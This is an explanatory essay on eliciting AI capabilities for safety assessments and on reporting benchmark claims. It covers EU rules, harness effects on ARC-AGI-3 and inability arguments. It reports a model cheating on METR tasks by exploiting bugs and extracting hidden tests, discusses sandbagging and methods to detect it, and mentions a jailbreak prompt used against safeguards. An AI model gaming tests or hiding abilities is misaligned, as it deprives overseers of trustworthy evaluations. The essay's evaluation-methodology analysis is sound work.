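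## Which measure safety assessments use, and which they need

Safety assessors test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or could do serious harm on its own. If they miss an ability, a developer may release a dangerous model, so they have a strong reason to look beyond the default assistant's score. European rules now also call for this.

### The European rules on elicitation

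The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, the chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations for such models since August 2026. The Commission can test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability.

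Developers who sign the Code must use elicitation that is at least "state of the art". It must minimise the risk of bringing out too little of a model's ability and of the model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. The Code's examples of methods include prompt engineering, better tools, more computation per answer and fine-tuning. Measuring default performance clearly doesn't meet this standard, and an assessor who used every method would be measuring something close to latent competence. But because the methods are only examples, a developer could omit fine-tuning and argue that the rest were sufficient.

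The Code also sets two minimums. Testers must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under assessment, which for a coding model might mean fine-tuning it as a hacking group would. They must also match the way the developer expects people to use the model, including the harness and tools, so they might need to give a coding model a terminal. The European Commission cites these minimums in its guidance on AI agents.

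The Code defines "the model", for the purpose of assessing risk, as all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A developer therefore cannot assess only the default assistant.

Testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, which a developer has trained to comply without refusing. Otherwise, testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In the invented example from earlier, excluding refusals raised the model's score from 76% to 83%. Tricking the released model into answering is a poor substitute because it can make the answers much worse. Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which tricking models reduced their accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%.

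The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also provides for access to internal activations and raw output probabilities where appropriate, which would allow the kind of probing researchers have used on chess models. After release, outside evaluators should get free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

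The Code also requires developers to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that fail. The Code gives no figure, but it mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments, which suggests a way to calculate one.

Suppose a developer considers a score of 90% on some set of tasks dangerous. The invented model scores 84% after light fine-tuning, 6 points below that threshold. But if users of the previous model eventually beat the developer's fine-tuned score by 10 points, the same error would put the new model at 94%, and the developer should treat the threshold as reached. The past errors have to come from assessments that used the same method. Adding those 10 points to the default score of 72% would give 82% and wrongly make the model look safe, because a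 default score usually falls further below what users eventually achieve than a fine-tuned score does.

Better measurement would allow smaller margins. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international list of research priorities, describes this as an important open research area.

### What companies report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reports on how each tested a recent model. The comparison dates from November 2025, and most of these models now have successors.

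| Model | Elicitation reported | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More reasoning, repeated attempts, tools, a harness, prompts revised after failures | Yes, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges, tools; custom training, harnesses and prompts "where relevant" | Yes, but the tests are not specified |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Harnesses, tools, prompt engineering, 10 to 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks | None listed |
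| Llama 4, Grok 4, R1, GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 did not make clear which tests used a helpful-only version, so readers can't tell whether a low score came from a model that might have refused. The comparison also doesn't identify any attacker whose skills the tests were meant to match, or any margin a developer added to its results.

Company policies are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. On the criteria for analysing and evaluating risk, the median was 17%, and a policy that matched the best company's score on every one of them would get only 39%.

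Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This makes a safety margin hard to apply, because a margin is measured from a limit, and nobody can work out whether a score of 84% is far enough below a limit such as "severe". Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments in documents and didn't measure what companies did, so a company could test more thoroughly than it has committed to.

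These documents are starting to have legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as one. A framework on the website of METR (2025), which tests advanced models, marks the passages it derives from the European Code. The framework requires state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". A developer could adopt that wording without deciding how many points to add to a test score.

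Test results from government bodies can also be hard to interpret. Riegler and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on a simulated attack on a company's network. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders, so the 30% figure may be closer to what an attacker could achieve.

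### One model with two levels of safeguards

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026). Anthropic had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing (Constellation Research, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). When a user asks Fable 5 a sensitive cybersecurity question, the service sends the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

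Someone who tested Fable 5 on cybersecurity through the public service would therefore be testing Opus 4.8 on some of the questions. A low score would accurately reflect what users get from the service, but it would not measure what Fable 5's weights can do, because Opus 4.8 would have produced some of the answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the two models, reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at the "high" effort setting, correcting Anthropic's earlier statement that it did best at "max". In Vending-Bench, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. An assessor who tested Fable 5 only at "max", the setting with the most computation, would have underestimated it.

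The release also led to a dispute about measurement. Later in June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the order was a response to a prompt that bypassed the safeguards and led the model to find software flaws. It replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without such a prompt. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after its researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

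Whether or not Anthropic was right about the flaws, its reply raises the question of how much a model adds to what people could already do. An assessor has to know this too, and none of the three measures of capability is enough to establish it on its own. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for rating ways to get around a model's safeguards. A finding scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in reasonable time, with a similar harness and no extra expert help.

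The arrangement has continued with the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls "two configurations" of one model. This description is useful because it separates what the model can do from what each group of users can get it to do.

### Capability and propensity

A model may be able to do something harmful but almost never do it. The Code therefore lists capabilities, such as hacking or long-term planning, separately from propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. For a harmful action that a model might take during a task,

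P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

Capability tests estimate the second factor. This division closely resembles Harding and Sharadin's separation of trying from succeeding, applied to an activity the developer hopes the model never tries.

How often a model attempts harm and how often it succeeds both matter because models carry out so many tasks. Suppose an assistant attempts something harmful once in 100,000 tasks and succeeds in 40% of those attempts. Over 10 million tasks, it would succeed about 40 times. A test of 1,000 tasks would probably show no attempts.

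Searching for the best prompt measures capability well but propensity poorly. If a prompt asks the model to play a burglar, the model may plan a burglary, but this is little evidence of what the default assistant does when asked to book a flight. A helpful-only model has a similar limitation. Its extra training may have changed which character answers, so its willingness to do harm isn't evidence about the released version. To measure propensity, assessors need to test the released version many times in realistic situations.

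Safety assessments need many repeated tests. If a model behaves well in all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 incidents in a million tasks. Even this limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

### Matching the measure to the threat

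Which measure an assessor needs depends on who might cause the harm and what access they have.

| Threat | What determines the harm | Measure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through a chat service | What a determined user can get from the model while its safeguards are running | Best elicited performance of the whole service, and of a helpful-only version in case the safeguards fail |
| Stolen or openly released weights | The attacker's skill, data and computing budget | Latent competence, plus any ability the attacker could afford to add |
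| Harmful action that nobody requested | How often the default assistant, or a character it drifts into, attempts harm and succeeds | Propensity in realistic use, and the best performance such a character might reach |
| Reliance by ordinary users | The questions and wording that ordinary people use | Default performance, including how much it varies |

For misuse through a chat service, assessors also need to know how well the safeguards stand up to repeated attempts. If each harmful request independently had a 99% chance of being stopped, a user who sent 100 different ones would get at least one through about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The developer can lower this figure by suspending the accounts of users who keep trying. The helpful-only version's score shows how much harm a request could do once it got through.

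When attackers have the weights, it doesn't much matter whether fine-tuning elicits an ability the original model already had or teaches it a new one, because someone with a stolen copy gets 84% either way. For this threat, an assessor should report how much data, money and expertise it takes to reach a dangerous score, and include training that plainly adds ability. Safeguards that run in the developer's own software, such as the one that sends questions to a different model, don't protect against this threat.

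It is hard to say which character's performance to measure when assessing harmful actions that nobody requested. The default assistant can drift into another character during a long conversation, but the *Assistant Axis* experiments did not show whether such characters are more or less capable than the default. Until someone tests this, the cautious choice is to assume that a character attempting harm could perform as well as the best character anyone has found.

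Maximum elicitation would mislead people who rely on a chatbot for everyday questions. If a clinic's staff type their questions without special preparation, the invented model scores 72%, and publishing 84% would encourage them to trust it too much. An average can also hide bad results. In *Principled Personas*, adding irrelevant details to a prompt sometimes lowered scores by almost 30 points. An assessor concerned with reliance should therefore report how far the score falls under ordinary variations in wording.

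### The case for maximum elicitation, and the objections

Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it. A developer that overestimates it may delay a release or add unnecessary safeguards, but one that underestimates it may publish weights that it can never recall, and people can keep improving their elicitation methods for years afterwards. A model's score can also depend heavily on how the model is set up. Riegler and colleagues cite a set of 89 computer tasks on which one model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the harness. An assessor who chose a poor harness could miss most of what the model can do.

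Thorough testing takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work, often just before a planned release, but a developer needs all of it only to claim that its model lacks an ability. If the first ten prompts bring out the ability, the assessor can stop and the developer can start work on safeguards. Some of the best methods also need few resources. In the experiments with password-locked models, a handful of good demonstrations often recovered most of the hidden performance. The Code allows lighter tests during development and exempts models that are no riskier than one already assessed.

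The search also has no natural end, because another prompt or another week of training could always raise the score. The Code limits the search by matching it to the likely attacker, so the effort needed depends on who that attacker is. Its separate rules on protecting weights from theft describe outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If "several months" means 80 working days, that group would put in 800 person-days, while five testers working for the suggested 20 business days would put in 100. Those testers would not match such a group unless they had much better tools or access.

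An assessor can also plot the score against effort and stop when the score levels off. This is sensible, but scores may level off because every prompt tried was of the same kind, as with the first prompts that Park and colleagues gave their image generator. Trying several unrelated methods, including fine-tuning, gives better grounds for stopping than trying many versions of one.

Riegler and colleagues argue that current tests overstate danger. They sent 225 harmful requests to each of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and had another language model judge the replies. The judge counted 40% of Claude Sonnet 4's replies as successful attacks, but a human reader found nothing in them that would help anyone do harm. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61% as successful and the human reader counted 46%. Only one person checked the replies, so the exact rates are uncertain. But three automated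 graders using a stricter standard also found far more harm in GPT-4o's replies than in Claude Sonnet 4's.

They also show how a model can get credit for work done by its harness. A system built around a small model with 1.2 billion weights found all nine flaws they had planted in a program. When they removed the handwritten parts of the system, such as a list of known attacks, the same model found no confirmed flaws.

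Both results are reasons to change how models are tested, but not to put less effort into elicitation. The first comes from poor marking, which assessors can fix by checking whether an answer would work. For the second, they can run the harness without the model, or with a weaker one, to find out how much the model contributes. If the harness is freely available, the combined result for model and harness is still the right one for estimating danger, since an attacker can use the same harness.

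Most users would never reach the results that maximum elicitation produces, so elicited scores are wrong for measuring reliance. But misuse depends on the most skilled and persistent people, and they can share what they find. A prompt may take a specialist months to discover and someone else a minute to copy. An assessor can report the default score, the elicited score and the effort needed to get from one to the other, so that readers can see whether that effort is beyond any plausible attacker.

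### Why failed tests set no ceiling

Harding and Sharadin point out that a failed test may only mean that the assessor used the wrong conditions. *What Lies Beyond Perception* gives another reason why tests set a minimum on capability and not a maximum, which is that their results depend on what the examiner can notice.

The theory starts from which inputs an agent can tell apart. Let P(s) be how the agent perceives an input s, and let E turn perceptions into replies, so the agent's reply to s is E(P(s)). If P(s) = P(s′), the agent cannot tell s and s′ apart and must reply in the same way to both.

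Suppose an examiner's answer key groups mountains by height and accepts "about 70 °C" as the boiling point of water on the summit of either Everest or K2. One model can calculate a slightly different temperature for each mountain, while another can give only the rough figure for the highest peaks. If both answer "about 70 °C", both pass. The examiner learns that each model draws the distinctions in the key, but not how much more the first model can do. The examiner can still catch a model that can't tell the summit of Everest from base camp by asking about both.

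In general, a model that draws every distinction its examiner draws can tell inputs apart well enough to pass any test the examiner can grade. The examiner won't notice if the model draws finer distinctions. Marking software can cause the same problem if it checks only the final answers to mathematics problems, because it then gives the same score to a model that can spot a flawed proof and one that can't. Harder questions won't help unless the marking also becomes more detailed.

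The theory also explains why a model's failure on a test doesn't show the upper limit of its capability. A model that can draw fine distinctions can ignore them and answer exactly as a weaker model would. If it does this perfectly, no test based on its answers can tell the two apart. This requires no intent to deceive. For example, a strong network that perfectly imitates Tom, aged six, gives the same answers as a network that knows only what Tom knows. This is a more formal version of janus's claim that a simulator's power sets no lower limit on its characters' performance.

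The proofs depend on strong assumptions: the model replies to the same input in the same way every time, carries nothing over from one question to the next, and distinguishes two inputs either completely or not at all. Chat models usually sample their answers at random, so a model that confuses two inputs might pass by luck. In the theory's basic test, this happens at most a quarter of the time for one such pair. If the examiner asks each question m times, it happens at most 4⁻ᵐ of the time, which is below 1 in 1,000 for five repetitions. The theory also guarantees detection only if the examiner asks about a pair the model confuses, and no examiner can ask every question.

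The theory has a more serious limitation for language models. A model that can copy out its prompt can, in the theory's sense, distinguish every prompt from every other, even if it understands none of them. Its wrong answers are then failures to use distinctions, and the theory explains much less about those. The result about perfect imitation still holds, but it proves only that a suitable set of replies exists, not that any actual model can or would produce them.

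### What an argument from inability must assume

These limits matter most when a developer argues that its model is safe because it is incapable. Stelling and colleagues call this an inability argument. They distinguish it from a control argument, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were capable, and from an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. An inability argument that rests on failed tests needs at least four premises:

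1. Nobody could cause the harm in question with a model that fails these tasks.
2. The marking would have recognised a success.
3. If the weights could support a success, at least one of the methods tried would have produced it.
4. Nobody in the threat scenario will find a better method before the next assessment.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* concludes that an inability argument based only on behaviour must assume that the model cooperates, meaning roughly that it shows the ability it has. This assumption falls under the third premise. A model can fail to cooperate because it is sandbagging, because the prompt selected a weak character, because the default assistant refuses such questions, or because the model didn't recognise what the tester wanted. Helpful-only training deals with refusals, and testing with a wide range of prompts makes a weak character a less likely explanation.

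Fine-tuning helps in a different way, because it changes the model instead of only prompting it. The theory's result about perfect imitation applies to a model whose weights stay fixed. Tice and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, changed models by adding random noise to their weights. In all 17 combinations of model and test, the noise significantly raised the scores of models that had been told to underperform, whereas it lowered the scores of models performing as well as they could. A rise in the score therefore suggests that the original failure was not due to inability. The absence of a rise is weaker evidence, because on a hard task the noise may destroy the ability before it can show in the score.

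Tests that fail to find a dangerous ability can be strong evidence, though not proof, that the model's weights don't support it. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the weights support such an ability. If the test methods would find it 90% of the time when it is there, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2% (0.02/0.82). If they would find it half the time, the chance falls only to about 11% (0.10/0.90).

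Assessors can estimate how often their methods find a hidden ability by testing them on models known to have one, such as the password-locked models. That estimate may be too high, because the locks on those models were simple and fairly easy to break. A developer that cannot show its methods would usually find an ability should assume the model has it, and base its argument for safety on its safeguards instead.

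## Capability claims in papers, leaderboards and model comparisons

Most people learn what a model can do from leaderboards, launch announcements or paper abstracts, which usually give one score per model. But in September 2026, one benchmark produced two very different scores for the same model on the same day.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal as they go, and the score compares how many actions a model needs with how many people needed. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's flagship model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

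The harnesses differ in what information they keep available to the model. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which also preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
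|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels because each is the best in its column. The Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. It also cost less, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run against $26,098 for the 62.7% run. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is hard to explain. ARC Prize scores only a single run, so some of the differences within a column may be due to chance.

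ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models across companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels.

Reports of the scores soon omitted the labels. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people then compared this score with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92.

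OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness was unfair to its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI staff, reports that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

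OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it. The same minimal interface doesn't suit every model equally, and OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. Sol's 38.3% still can't be compared directly with Astra's 99.9%, because Sol played the public games and Astra played a set that ARC Prize keeps mostly private.

The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. Astra's lead over Opus 5 with the Standard harness is therefore weak evidence of how the two would compare if each had the best available harness.

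### When the model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as success. For Sol, that decision changed one result by a factor of more than 20.

METR (2026) gave Sol a set of software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. On one task, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

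| If cheating counts as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| No attempt (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its strongest competitors.

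Discarding the cheating resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of keeping only outputs directed at the task. But their perturbation test can miss some cheating. Suppose a task asks for a list of bookings in date order, and the model copies the expected list from a hidden file. If the evaluator changes the bookings and updates the file to match, the copied answer changes too, just as it would if the model had sorted the bookings itself. To catch the copying, the evaluator has to change only the file.

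Even with a reliable test, discarding the attempts in which a model cheated can mislead. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three honestly, fails one honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 90% if it counts as success, and 75% (three out of four) if the evaluator discards those six attempts. If the model had worked honestly on all ten, it could have solved anywhere from three to nine. The 75% is right only if it would have done as well on the six tasks as on the other four, and a model that cheats when it gets stuck would have done worse.

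Discarding attempts works better for refusals than for cheating. A model usually refuses a question because of its subject, which may have little to do with its difficulty, while cheating may well depend on difficulty. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which matter most for estimating a time horizon of many hours.

Their account does suggest that testing under other conditions would be better. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so an evaluator could close the loopholes, state the rules more clearly and run the tasks again. Until someone does this, counting cheating as failure gives a reasonable estimate of what a user who needs honest work would get. Successful exploits belong in a separate report, since finding a hidden answer file is a skill that matters for security.

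### What academic papers leave out

METR published enough detail for readers to see how much its result depended on one decision, but academic papers often don't. For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of 112,303 records, 18,574 reported tests of named models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They used a language model to record, from each title and abstract, which models the researchers had tested and whether the researchers drew conclusions about those models or about AI in general. The language model also read the full text of the 4,766 papers that had a readable copy available. Gringras and Salahshoor coded a sample themselves to check its work.

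They also cite Ko and colleagues' smaller audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals. The table shows how many papers in each audit gave the details a reader would need.

| Detail | Ko and colleagues | Gringras and Salahshoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | |
| Exact prompt | 49.1% | |
| Randomness of the answers | 15.1% | |
| Whether the model could search the web | 6.3% | |
| Date of the test | 50.9% | 18.4% |
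| Whether reasoning was on or off | | 21.2% of papers on reasoning models |

The high figure for reporting model versions probably doesn't hold outside leading journals. The audit classed the main model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 995 papers from 2025 and 2026. Only 207 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3, and most of the rest said "ChatGPT" without giving a version.

Despite these gaps, about 52% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a whole. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract says that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads either one can't tell how limited the test was.

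Small losses from several settings can compound. If nine settings each independently reduce a model's performance by 5%, the model keeps 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of its original performance. Gringras and Salahshoor use this calculation as an illustration and note that real settings interact, so a good choice of one can make up for a poor choice of another.

The typical paper in the audit also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, with a median gap of 10.45 points on an index of general capability on which GPT-5 scores 150. This figure is less certain than the findings on omissions, because most papers gave no test date and the audit usually assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Nobody repeated the tests, so the audit does not show that any paper's result would change with a newer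 model or better settings.

### Comparing one model with another

Even a paper that reports all its settings has to choose them, and when it compares models the choice can decide the winner. The evaluator can give every model the same prompt or give each model the prompt that suits it best. Here are two invented models on the same test:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 74% | 66% |
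| Second model | 68% | 73% |

Suppose one model leads another by 6 points with prompt A and trails it by 7 with prompt B. If each model gets its better prompt, they are almost level. Real rankings can be just as unstable. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that the ranking of leading models in mathematics could change with prompt formatting, the random seed and even the hardware.

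Harding and Sharadin offer their account partly as a basis for fairer comparisons. On that account, comparing two models' abilities means looking for good conditions for each separately and counting only genuine attempts.

On a test of 500 questions, using one shared prompt takes 500 runs per model, while trying 50 prompts takes 25,000. Checking every answer against two altered versions of its question brings the total to 75,000. Two models being compared may also attempt different questions. If one refuses the hundred hardest, its score on the rest will be misleadingly high, so the evaluator should compare them only on questions that both attempted.

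The search also has to be equally thorough for each model. This is difficult when a company compares its own model with a rival's, because the company knows its own model's quirks and has a reason to keep looking for improvements. The Next Web reports that several scores in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra changed after publication. Sol's score on a test of hacking skill, for example, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy.

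A shared prompt is the better choice when the evaluator can't search equally hard for a good prompt for each model, or when users will ask whichever model they have the same plain question. Separate prompts give a better idea of what each model can do. Someone choosing a model for a product needs a comparison that uses separate prompts and the harness they intend to use.

### Comparing models with people

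People take tests under different conditions from models, usually with instructions and often with practice and feedback. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where this changed the result. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects, as in "The keys that the guard near the doors holds are heavy", where "are" must agree with "keys". Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

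The examples may have taught the models something, but the training could have taught the people something too, so the matched comparison is still fairer. Millière and Rathkopf ask only that auxiliary demands hinder the model about as much as they hinder the person, so matched conditions don't have to be identical.

ARC Prize aims to give people and models the same procedure, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard this is. It was tested on about 500 members of the public, who needed no experience with puzzles. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to their situation than the Standard harness is. But the participants had no scratch pad, while both harnesses give the model some kind of written record. In a third setup, Astra could also run code, and it wrote a maze-solving program for one of the games. ARC Prize attributes that performance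 to the model and its tools together and doesn't treat it as comparable with the human results.

How good Sol's 38.3% looks also depends on whether it is compared with a human score of 100% or 48%. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public ones, because the score also depends on the number of actions.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among people who completed the level. It leaves out those who got stuck, who might have needed many more actions, so it is a stricter standard than the typical player. But Astra had software designed to suit it. Anyone who reports that a model has matched people should say which people and under what conditions.

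### How much of the best prompt is luck

The upward bias from picking the best of 50 prompts, about 4.5 points in the earlier example with 500 questions, is larger on shorter tests. Consider a test of 198 questions, the length of GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% with every one of 50 prompts. The standard error of each score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 198) ≈ 0.033,

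or 3.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best prompt would on average appear to score 77%, a gain of 7 points that doesn't exist. If the evaluator tried 50 prompts on one model and a single prompt on an equally good rival, the first model would seem to be 7 points ahead.

How far shared questions reduce this bias depends on how many of them the model is unsure of. Suppose the model always gets 60% of the questions right, always gets 20% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Its average is still 70%, but only the last group can make one prompt's score differ from another's. The standard error that matters is then

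√(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 198) ≈ 0.016,

and the best of 50 prompts looks about 3.6 points better by chance instead of 7.

Prompts can also differ in quality. Suppose their true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score has an independent error of 3.3 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3.3²), or about 3.9 points, so the best of 50 prompts scores about 8.7 points above average. On average, only 2² / (2² + 3.3²) of this lead, or roughly 27%, reflects a real difference in quality, which amounts to a little over 2 points.

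Scoring the chosen prompt on held-out questions, which played no part in the choice, removes the bias but makes the score less precise. If the evaluator has only the 198 questions, they can choose the prompt on 99 and report its score on the other 99, which raises the standard error to 4.6 points. An evaluator who dislikes the held-out score and goes back to try another prompt has started selecting on those questions too, which brings back the bias.

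### How to report a capability

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist of 13 items for reporting tests of language models, covering such details as the model version, the date and the reasoning setting. Much of what a reader needs fits into one sentence:

> We tested [weights and date], prompted as [character or exact prompt], in [harness, tools and reasoning effort]. We chose this prompt from [number] prompts by comparing them on [the same or separate] questions. With [number] attempts per task, the model succeeded on [score and margin of error] of [tasks]. This is its [typical or best] performance.

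For the invented model from earlier, the claim might read: "The March 2026 weights of Model M, prompted as a chemistry examiner, answered 76% (± 4 points) of 500 questions correctly, without tools and with one attempt per question. We chose this prompt from 50 by testing them on separate questions. This is the model's best performance; the default assistant scored 72%."

The published Astra result can be reported in the same form: "GPT-6 Astra, with the prompt in ARC Prize's Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% on the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3 in a single run. This was the highest score among six effort levels."

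A claim of inability needs the same details. Instead of "Model M cannot score 80%", the evaluator could write, "The March 2026 weights of Model M scored below 80% on these questions with each of the 50 prompts we tried, without tools and with one attempt per question. We did not try fine-tuning."
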